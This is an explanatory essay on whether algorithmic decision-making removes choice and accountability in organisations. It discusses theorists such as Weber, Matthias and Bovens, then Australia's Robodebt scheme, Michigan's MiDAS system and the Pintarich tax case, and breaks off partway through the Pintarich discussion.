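# Does algorithmic decision-making end choice and identifiable accountability in organisations?

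## The claim, and what choice and accountability mean

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed output to decide, or strongly influence, what an organisation does in a particular case. The output may come from fixed rules that someone wrote, such as a formula for a benefit payment, or from a trained model, a program whose internal settings a computer has fitted to past examples. Banks use such outputs to grant or refuse credit, employers to shortlist applicants, insurers to approve treatment, and public agencies to decide who gets an inspection, a visa or a bill. The practice is older than the current wave of artificial intelligence, and much of it is simple arithmetic.

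Some organisation theorists argue that when an organisation lets algorithms decide, nobody in it really chooses any more, and nobody can say clearly who should answer for it when something goes wrong. Critics reply that people still choose, only earlier and elsewhere. The two sides disagree partly because they often use "choice" and "accountability" to mean different things.

### Forster's Machine and Weber's two rationalities

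The usual starting point is *Insights from "the machine stops" to better understand rational assumptions* (Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond, 2020), an essay in which three management scholars use a 1909 short story by the English novelist E. M. Forster as a guide to algorithms in organisations. In the story, people live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine brings them air, food and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine anymore, and many have begun to worship it. When it breaks down, they die. Vashti trusts the Machine, while her son Kuno wants to see the surface of the earth for himself. The essay treats them as embodiments of two kinds of rationality that the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished.

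Weber called action formally rational so far as it rests on calculation and on general rules that treat everyone alike, and substantively rational so far as it serves a value the actor cares about, such as need, fairness or loyalty. A housing office that ranks applicants by points is formally rational. An official there who asks whether the family at the top of the list really needs the flat more than the next one is reasoning substantively. *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, 2022), a later essay that shares two authors with the first, describes the earlier concern as the "subordination of substantive rationality to formal rationality".

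Forster's story is not evidence about software, and his Machine bears little resemblance to a trained model. Vesa and den Hond see a more mundane mechanism in real firms. Hanken, the Finnish business school where they did their research, explained it to managers in *AI can become your next strategic problem*. Complex algorithms become black boxes that managers cannot follow, yet the firm needs them to stay competitive. Managers who rely on them too heavily lose sight of what the tools were for and slide into "learned helplessness", in which they serve the algorithm instead of being served by it. This reliance also hurts the firm commercially, because an algorithm can analyse only past events, which are a poor guide in a turbulent market.

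Hanken's summary ends by placing final responsibility for corporate conduct with human management. On this account, a manager who has stopped choosing should still answer for that conduct. Showing that algorithms end choice is therefore not enough to show that they end accountability, which needs a further argument.

### From reckoning to a decision nobody made

Moser and colleagues base the fuller version on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is calculation over data, under rules and goals that someone has defined beforehand. Judgment means deciding in light of the social and historical setting and the different ways things could turn out, and it takes imagination, reflection and empathy. Reckoning does not include judgment, but judgment may include reckoning. For example, a doctor can work out a dose by formula and then reconsider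 it for the particular patient.

The argument starts from the claim that values can enter reckoning only as "stable ex ante givens", settings that somebody fixed before the case arrived. A model that predicts loan default treats default as the thing that matters. Whether default should count against an applicant whose shop went under in a flood falls outside what the model can calculate. Moser and colleagues follow the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that people work out which values are at stake while dealing with a situation. Dewey thought that people who only apply a ready-made standard are not judging at all.

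Next, the organisation takes the output as the decision. Lindebaum, Vesa and den Hond call this a "calcucision", a calculation that people accept as though someone had decided. Once this becomes routine, people stop exercising judgment. Designers can include a moral consideration in the software only by restating it in the language of software, which makes it one more quantity in the calculation. Moser and colleagues call this "ontological assimilation", and they see the contrast between judgment and calculation in the COVID-19 pandemic. In some countries officials kept questioning the data and weighing the social and economic harm of each measure, while in others governments let the reproduction number and hospital capacity determine their actions. Moser and colleagues do not compare results between the two groups, so the example illustrates the distinction but does not test it.

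The last step concerns accountability. If nobody judged, nobody has reasons of their own to give. Moser and colleagues touch on this only briefly, citing work by Vesa and Janne Tienari on AI as an ideology of rationality that lets its owners exert control without having to answer for it. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, makes it central to his case. He imagines a job applicant rejected by an AI-assisted recruitment system. The recruiter says the recommendation came from the software, and the supplier points to the statistical model. The engineers say they only designed the architecture, the managers say they followed procedure, and all of them may be telling the truth.

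### A strong form and a weak form

This argument has a strong form, in which automation ends choice and accountability altogether, and a weak form, in which it moves them to other people and other moments and weakens them in the process. The theorists are closer to the weak form than their rhetoric suggests, at least about the present. Moser and colleagues describe three scenarios. In scenario A, algorithmic reckoning leads and morality itself eventually becomes algorithmic. They call this a "dystopian extension" of a current trend and say the 2020 essay elaborated it. In scenario B, people stay in charge and use algorithms as tools, which Moser and colleagues consider naive. In scenario C, the one they believe in, judgment and reckoning already shape decisions together. They fear that organisations that imagine themselves in B will drift from C into A.

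Related work on consumers and citizens makes a similarly moderate claim. *The Post-Choice Society* argues that predictive algorithms are "decentring" choice, replacing many choices without abolishing choice.

Moser and colleagues examine the safeguards in the computer scientist Virginia Dignum's account of responsible AI and find each inadequate. Translating values into design requirements, they argue, is assimilation again. Giving the software some form of moral reasoning means formalising an ethical theory, picking at random between bad options, or using survey preferences, which reduces judgment to "a popular vote". They say least about governance structures and codes of conduct for the people who build and run the systems, citing research on how poorly such codes control behaviour. This is the weakest part of their case because, although ethics codes are ineffective, governance also covers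 appeals, audits and laws that name a responsible person, and evidence about codes does not apply to those.

Their own account also leaves room for one kind of choice, because they write that no AI system works until people have defined its purpose, its goal and the categories of its data. This is design-level choice, which covers whether to automate and which rule, data, goal and threshold the system will use. Case-level choice is the choice about one person, claim or transaction, made by someone who could have chosen otherwise. Automation puts case-level choice at risk, but it cannot remove design-level choice, though it may leave it to very few people.

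In *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts*, Boos (2024) argues that it is misleading to say that a program makes the choice in each case. Deciding, in the ordinary sense, means selecting among options at one's own discretion and forming an intention to act, and a program does neither. Given an input *x*, it returns the *y* that its instructions determine. The same is true of a trained model, since the training is itself an algorithm. A determinist might say the same of a loan officer, but one can ask the officer to reconsider. Boos therefore attributes the decision to the organisation, which uses the program to solve a problem of its own. The program determines, for instance, that an applicant is a high risk, and the organisation has arranged for an action, such as a refusal, to follow.

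Institutional design determines how closely the action follows the algorithm's output. Boos classifies arrangements on this basis, according to whether the algorithm has a suggesting, offloading or superseding role relative to people. She excludes from the definition software that only prepares material for them. The more the output determines the action, the less choice remains in individual cases, but she also points out that there was often little of it before. For example, officials who award five scholarships a year at an educational institution follow criteria, rules and a hierarchy designed to limit personal discretion, yet we readily call the result a decision. A before-and-after comparison has to use such an official as its baseline, rather than a wise and unhurried judge.

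### What it takes to be accountable

In everyday use, "accountable" is often just a compliment. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability more strictly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments, regulators and employers can all be forums, and so can an affected person if someone has given them the power to demand an answer.

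*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* applies the idea to software. An organisation that defers to an automated output must give the people it affects reasons for the system's design and operation, and may face a sanction if those reasons are inadequate. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adds that accountability proceeds in stages, from information to justification to judgment with sanctions and redress, and that problems at an early stage undermine the later ones. People who cannot find out how a system reached a result cannot contest it. This also harms the organisation, which never hears the complaints that would have revealed a fault.

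Responsibility, liability and auditability are different things. Suppose a bank's scoring model refuses a shopkeeper a loan because of a clerical error in her file.

- Moral responsibility falls on whoever had the control and the foresight to prevent the error, whether or not anyone ever asks them about it.
- Legal liability is the bank's exposure to a court order, and in some areas of law it arises without any fault.
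- Auditability means that someone could reconstruct the refusal from an audit trail, a time-ordered record of the inputs, the version of the model, the score, and whatever staff did with it.
- Accountability exists only if the bank has to explain the refusal to someone, perhaps the shopkeeper or an ombudsman, who can challenge the explanation and make something follow from it.

The bank could have a flawless audit trail and still not be accountable, if nobody outside the bank is allowed to see it. It could also be liable for a refusal that no employee is to blame for.

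Heilbrunn makes more of the difference between auditability and accountability than most writers do. Auditability, he writes, is about whether people followed the procedure, and accountability is about who should answer for the decision itself. Firms now archive their data, record their model versions and timestamp every human intervention, but in his view they have become worse at finding someone who takes responsibility for the outcome: "Traceability expands while accountability shrinks." He explains this partly through what the philosopher Günther Anders called the Promethean gap, the distance between what people can produce and what they can understand. In his example, a credit officer acts on a score that neither she nor her branch manager can fully explain. The data scientists know the model's architecture but can't explain every prediction, and the executives approved a system whose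 workings they never mastered.

No measurement supports the paradox. The recruiter and the credit officer are invented examples from a discussion paper that was not peer reviewed. It is also hard to see why records in themselves would make the answerable person harder to find, since a forum cannot judge anything without information. A more modest reading seems right to methodical critics and defenders alike, namely that an audit trail is necessary for accountability but an organisation may be tempted to offer it as a substitute. The trail also needs a competent reader, as the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?* (2019) states: "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience".

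Heilbrunn also asks for more than Bovens does. For him, an accountable person must have exercised reflective judgment and must understand the decision. Bovens's definition allows a minister to answer to parliament, or a company to a court, for a calculation that neither of them understood. Much of the disagreement about whether accountability has "ended" comes from this difference. Accountability in Heilbrunn's sense was already rare in large organisations before they had computers. In Bovens's sense, it ends when the forum, the duty to explain or the consequences disappear, which an outsider can check. Bovens's standard is more useful for testing the claim, though it can count an organisation as accountable even when everyone inside it has stopped exercising judgment.

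### Ways for the answerable person to go missing

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the debate its best-known term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and foresee what it will do. He argued that neither the maker nor the operator can do so with a machine that learns in use, so it would be unjust to blame them. The machine cannot take the blame either. That leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. An example would be a fraud model that retrains itself every night and starts to flag customers for a reason nobody chose or foresaw. A fixed formula would not create such a gap, because the people who write it can work out what it will do before they switch it on.

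The problem of many hands is that so many people share responsibility for an outcome that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. For example, a family might get a bill it does not owe after an analyst picks the data, a supplier builds the model, a manager sets the threshold and a clerk sends the letter. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980, writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing.

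In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a British writer on economics and finance, describes accountability sinks, arrangements that deliver a decision but leave the person affected with no one who can change it or answer for it. For example, an airline employee tells a passenger that she has lost her seat but has no power over the policy that caused this. An accountability sink does not need a computer. It may also suit the organisation, so there is reason for suspicion when managers present one as a technical limitation.

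Sometimes the wrong person is held accountable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flying had given them little practice for the situation they faced when they had to take over.

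Elish's cases break a general rule stated by Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) in *Taming artificial intelligence*, that accountability for an AI system should match control over it. Control enables people to bring about good outcomes, and accountability gives them a motive to try. Grote and colleagues also accept part of Matthias's premise, because they hold that systems that adapt on their own reduce control even for the experts who create them.

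Each problem needs a different remedy. A legislature can close a responsibility gap for practical purposes by deciding beforehand who will pay and who will explain. Where there are many hands, one named role should have authority over the whole process. Where there is a sink, people need a way to appeal to somebody who can reverse the result. Where there is a crumple zone, the blame should move up to the people who designed the job. An organisation that has a clerk "approve" outputs on a screen may appear to have removed a sink when it has actually created a crumple zone.

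### The case against

Joachim Meyer, an engineering professor at Tel Aviv University, disputes the first half of the claim. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) observes that people make decisions at every stage of algorithmic decision support, even though it looks like a mechanical process. They decide whether to use an algorithm for a given task, how to produce its output, and what to do with that output.

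The first of these already involves law, cost, the relative quality of human and machine decisions, and the feelings of the people concerned. An algorithm can process thousands of credit applications an hour, while a person needs several minutes for one. Somebody has to choose how much delay to accept so that a person sees every application. Building the algorithm requires further choices about which data to use and from what period, and the effects of these choices are hard to predict. For example, Meyer cites research in which including race in a college admissions algorithm could make admissions both fairer and more efficient, although leaving it out seems reasonable.

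People also keep some freedom in how they use these systems. In a review of clinical settings that Meyer reports, practitioners used the available decision support on average only 34.2% of the times they could have. Such figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that managers are helpless, although experiments have also found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A call-centre worker with a quota may also have much less freedom than a doctor with professional standing and an optional tool.

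This refutes the strong claim about choice. It counts less against the weak one, since the choices about data and thresholds were made earlier, by people the applicant will never meet. Meyer himself calls the human decisions inside these systems "largely unspecified". *Transparent to whom?* goes further, saying that those who create algorithms may make arbitrary decisions at every stage and that these stay out of view. Decisions that nobody wrote down are still choices, but it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them.

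In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can strengthen accountability by making discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects an applicant may conceal the real reason, or may not know it. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one fact about the applicant, run the program again and see whether the answer changes. The investigator can also look at what the designers told the program to predict, and from which data. Kleinberg and his co-authors say this advantage exists in practice only if the law makes organisations keep the necessary records and open them to examination, a condition their admirers sometimes omit.

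Kleinberg and colleagues agree with Moser and colleagues that an algorithm forces somebody to fix values in advance, but they disagree about whether this is harmful. Moser and colleagues object that values set beforehand cannot respond to the particular case. Kleinberg and colleagues see an opportunity, because a court or a legislature can see and dispute a trade-off that designers have had to state precisely. Both could be right, since an explicit threshold may be easier to challenge as a policy and still be the wrong way to treat the shopkeeper with the error in her file. Which matters more will depend on how much the cases differ and on whether anyone actually disputes the threshold.

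Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that Matthias and his successors use too narrow an idea of responsibility. Holding someone responsible covers several practices. We may trace an act to a person's character, ask for reasons, or impose a sanction, and when one of these does not fit a case, another often will. People have adapted such practices to new kinds of agents before, and Tigard thinks they can also adapt them to new technologies. This is a persuasive answer to the claim that responsibility becomes impossible. It offers less to someone facing an accountability sink, who cannot reach anyone with the power to reverse the decision, even if society has all the concepts it needs to hold the company responsible.

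The last objection concerns the standard of comparison. Much of this literature describes human judgment as imaginative, empathetic and alert to context, but in practice it can also be tired, prejudiced or absent. Przegalinska, a researcher at Kozminski University in Warsaw, rejects the opposition of AI to judgment and asks how to build systems in which human and machine capacities "genuinely complement each other". That is a fair correction, but it does not show whether a given organisation has built such a system. Human review, in which a person examines an output before or after it takes effect, is meaningful only if that person has the information, time and authority to change the output.

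So the dispute turns largely on facts about particular organisations, and an investigator who wanted to settle it for one of them would have to find out four things:

1. Who could have chosen otherwise? The answer may differ between the design level, where someone picked the rule and the threshold, and the case level, where someone dealt with the person affected.
2. What record existed of the inputs, the output and the human actions, and who was able to read it?
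3. If a person reviewed the output, did that reviewer have the information, the time and the authority to change it?
4. Who answered in the end, to whom, with what consequence, and after how long?

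## Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government billed hundreds of thousands of people for welfare overpayments that in many cases had never happened. It began with pilots in 2015, moved online in 2016 and collapsed in late 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that the calculation behind it could not prove a debt. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, mostly under the name Centrelink, while the Department of Social Services handled policy and the law.

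The software contained no trained model, and its central calculation was simple enough to do by hand, so it left no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. But for other reasons, people who received a bill found it very hard to get anyone to answer for it.

### From a tax record to a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office has cruder information, namely what each employer paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, explained how Human Services got from one to the other in the overview of her final report, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces:

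1. The system compared the income an employer had reported to the tax office with the income the person had reported to the department.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain the difference.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
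4. The system then worked out what benefit the person should have received in each fortnight on that average income, and treated anything paid above this as a debt.
5. The department demanded the money, often with a 10 per cent penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, take a tax refund or send in debt collectors.

An invented case with simplified benefit rules shows the flaw. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and then loses her job. She earns nothing for the other 13, reports this truthfully and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The rules let her earn $100 a fortnight and reduce her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar above that. She earns nothing while receiving the benefit, so she owes nothing.

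Her employer told the tax office only that it paid her $26,000 during the year. The system divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including when she was out of work. On that income she would lose (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = $450 of her benefit and keep $50. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,850, and the penalty raises the bill to $6,435. If the employer had given the dates she worked, the average would have been right and no debt would have appeared, but employers only had to specify the financial year.

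Mia could have answered the letter promptly and still received the bill. The department asked people to confirm the employer's figure, and she did earn $26,000 that year. Nobody warned her that confirming the figure would let the system average it.

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but a mismatch only started an inquiry. A compliance officer reviewed the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific pay records. Officers did this for the roughly 20,000 files a year that seemed most likely to involve a large overpayment. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 notices a week.

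The system was designed to remove these officers, because the forecast savings depended on it. The officials who set it up deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and compliance officers had instructions to direct them there. People now had to disprove a debt by finding payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. A 2015 pilot had already shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

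In 2015 the department had also run a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still raised a debt from the employer's figure if nobody replied. The legal fault was therefore in the rule, which a clerk could apply as well as a computer, although automation made it easier to apply repeatedly.

### Who chose the rule

Human Services officials devised the scheme in 2014, under a government that had promised to reduce debt. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services around the end of that year and was later prime minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

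Late in 2014 lawyers inside Social Services objected that averaging might not comply with the law, which required the department to consider what people had actually earned in each fortnight. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015 Human Services sent Morrison and Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, a minute reporting Social Services' advice that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

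By 3 March the warning had disappeared, and the proposal that officials had drafted for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the government would assess income as before. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March, less than five weeks after Morrison signed the minute. The government expected the package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this proposal.

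Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed averaging had been dropped in the meantime. The proposal still covered 866,857 possible overpayments, and the estimate of gross savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. She also pointed out that an honest proposal would have required Parliament to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and that the government would certainly have met opposition.

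### The warnings, and the bodies that received them

Within months of the online launch, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Some had first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Journalists also reported a young man's suicide. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services and explained exactly how averaging produced false debts. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked people who complained about it in the media.

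The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services gave him a new opinion from one of its in-house lawyers, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that Human Services had since adjusted the process to meet the concern. He decided not to question the scheme's legality in his April 2017 report, which ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was lawful.

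People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they had the confidence and could work out what had happened from papers that explained almost nothing. Tribunal members set aside a number of debts because an average is not evidence of what someone actually earned. Human Services complied with each ruling but kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people could hardly learn that others had won on the same point. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services, in a draft, that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or asked the firm to finish it.

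Two people then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers told the Department of Human Services in March 2019 that the law did not support the debt. The department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The Solicitor-General's advice followed in September, and in November the government settled the second case, *Amato*, with a court declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The declaration concerned the evidence and did not address whether a computer's output is a legal decision, the issue in *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case.

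People who reached the tribunal found someone who could cancel their own debt, though nobody there could stop the rule. Most people never got that far, and for several years the scheme was an accountability sink even though it had staff to handle inquiries. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that gave no reason for the debt and, at times, no contact number, and offices that often could not resolve the problem in person or by telephone. The department had to hire short-term staff to deal with the inquiries, and many lacked the knowledge the work required.

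### How the inquiry traced the choices

The scheme's critics got a more powerful forum only because the government changed. The Labor Party won the May 2022 election and set up the Royal Commission that August. A royal commission can summon witnesses, question them under oath and demand documents, and refusing to comply is an offence. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Holmes issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence over 303 hours.

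The most important documents were ordinary government papers: the signed minute, the Cabinet proposal, the legal opinions and the accompanying emails. A perfect log of the software's calculations would have shown that Mia's $26,000 became $1,000 a fortnight, but not who knew that this was unlawful.

Holmes still had to infer some of what people knew. She considered whether Kathryn Campbell, who had been the head of Human Services, could have missed that the Cabinet proposal was misleading. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* recounts that Holmes thought this would have been an extraordinary oversight for someone so experienced. Holmes concluded that Campbell knew and "chose to stay silent".

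Several recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address the weeks between the minute and the Cabinet decision. The Commission recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on the question. Holmes also wanted the government to stop keeping papers secret merely because they had gone to Cabinet. Outsiders might then learn of a suppressed warning without waiting for an election and a royal commission.

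### Who paid

A Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* that the government had raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. After the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose a class action, it announced in May 2020 that it would refund what people had paid and cancel the rest. According to Holmes, it refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion. In November 2020 the government settled the class action for a further $112 million, which The Conversation describes as interest.

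Tracing the choices behind Robodebt also led to more compensation for the people harmed by them. The Royal Commission uncovered evidence that the lawyers had not had in 2020, and the lawyers appealed against the old settlement in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million, more than four times the earlier sum, and the Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026. SBS, the public broadcaster, reported that about 125,000 people had registered, which makes the average payment roughly $3,800.

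*New robodebt class action settlement*, a page by Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, describes two compensation options for claimants. They can take a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or have their losses individually assessed, with the first payments expected in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 and chooses an assessment may therefore wait twelve years. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to exempt the payments from certain rules that could otherwise have let the government take part of them back.

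### Who faced consequences

The money came from taxpayers. Individuals have faced much lighter consequences. In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes referred Morrison, Campbell and four other officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body then only days old. The commission first declined to investigate and did not begin until April 2025. It put a deputy commissioner in charge because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

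The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison welcomed this as clearing him of the allegation that he had misled Cabinet.

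The commission established on the balance of probabilities who had misled whom. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions from its own investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings.

Employment law offered another route. A taskforce of the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell committed twelve of the breaches, which included failing to make sure that anyone sought legal advice and creating a culture that stopped people from raising problems properly. Many of the people behind a scandal of this kind have left by the time it comes to light, and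 Holmes had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former staff and to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads.

In Robodebt, the 2014 lawyers had identified the fault before the scheme existed, and two officials deceived colleagues or an investigator in ways that helped to hide it. This differs from Heilbrunn's example of the rejected job applicant, where everyone may be truthful in denying responsibility. The organisation's leaders wanted the savings, which depended on a rule and on the absence of staff. The organisation had not gradually come to serve a machine it no longer understood. The strong claim that automation ends choice fails here, since named people made the choice within a few weeks and left a record of it.

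The weaker claim, that automation reduces accountability and moves it away from the people affected, has much better support. A compliance officer who had rung Mia would have learned within minutes that she was out of work from January. The design removed that officer, who was the person most likely to notice the error and the easiest to complain to. Accountability for the rule as a whole remained, but it took a court case, a change of government and a royal commission. Concealment caused much of the delay, and officials can conceal legal advice about a paper form as easily as about a program. But while the concealment lasted, the automated system sent out 20,000 unchecked notices a week, which an office of clerks could not have done.

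Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, argue that the best protection against such systems is a strong culture of ethics and mechanisms for accountability. Australia already had in-house lawyers, an ombudsman and a tribunal, and each encountered the decisive objection at some point, but none of them could or would make the department stop.

### The law on automated decisions since

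Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. She said people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language where they use automated decisions, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. This last recommendation resembles the condition that Kleinberg and his co-authors set. She also wanted the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

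The government accepted these recommendations, at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* reports a public consultation that drew more than 40 submissions. No framework had become law by 7 September 2026, when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. It would also generally bar them from automating judgments that the law leaves to an official's discretion. Private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

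In August 2026, Parliament passed a bill allowing more automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for support for disabled people, amid denials about the part automation would play (Weisenberger, 2026, *Robodebt encore?*). Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sacher (2026), both of the University of Technology Sydney, called it baffling that, after Robodebt, the bill would allow automated decisions "with so few safeguards".

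A right of review is also limited in practice because people may not know that automation caused their problem. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, tests the post-Robodebt arrangements on a hypothetical flawed system, and one of his first questions is how citizens would discover that automation might be the problem. Carney, a lawyer and former tribunal member, had earlier criticised averaging and helped to persuade a tribunal that it was unlawful, but most people who received a Robodebt letter could not have known that averaging had been used.

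### Michigan's MiDAS

The US state of Michigan had made a similar mistake two years earlier, but it accused people of fraud. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' reports with employers' and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over time, in its case over the weeks of a quarter. The agency sent people a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the agency could seize wages and tax refunds to collect it.

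The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015. State reviews later concluded that the great majority of them had been wrong. The reviews also found many errors, though a smaller proportion, in cases that staff had partly handled. Involving staff evidently reduced errors, but many innocent people were still found to have committed fraud, probably because staff were working from the same mismatches and unanswered questionnaires.

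Claimants had to fight for years over whether they could sue at all. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2022 that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million, so the public paid the compensation, as in Australia. In *Cahoo*, a federal case, claimants sued individual officials and the companies that had helped to build and run the system. An appeals court refused in 2019 to give the officials immunity at an early stage, but in 2023 it upheld judgment for the remaining officials and companies.

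## Court rulings on when a computer's output is a decision, and whose

The Michigan claimants spent years finding out whom they could sue. Courts elsewhere have had to settle the more basic question of whether a computer's output is a decision and, if so, who made it. This matters because people can usually appeal against a decision, ask for the reasons behind it, or rely on it when they make their own plans. A judge can look for a person who actually made up their mind, or can treat an organisation as the decision-maker because somebody ought to answer for the result, whether or not anyone there thought about the case.

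### A promise that no official had decided to make

Joe Pintarich, an Australian property owner, had failed to file his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement for about $1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

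According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December and understood their agreement differently. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to show his bank. Celantano wrote in his note that Pintarich would pay the tax itself, $821,762.75, while the tax office continued to consider the interest.

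Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter with a Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom and sent it from another location, and Celantano never read it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest got there. The bank relied on the letter in lending Pintarich the money, and he paid on the due date. In February, Celantano told the accountant that the interest was still under review. In May, the office refused to waive most of it and demanded another $344,604.90.

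Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest, in the December letter, and could not use it again to reach a worse result for him. All three appeal judges agreed with him that the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would clear the whole account, but he lost the appeal by two to one.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest has two parts, "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and "an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The letter could be the manifestation. But Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000. Nobody else in the office had considered the request, so there was no decision. The judges took their test from a case about a refugee tribunal, in which everyone accepted that the tribunal member had reached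 a conclusion and the only dispute was whether he could still change it. They conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and make official letters less reliable, but they expected such cases to be rare.

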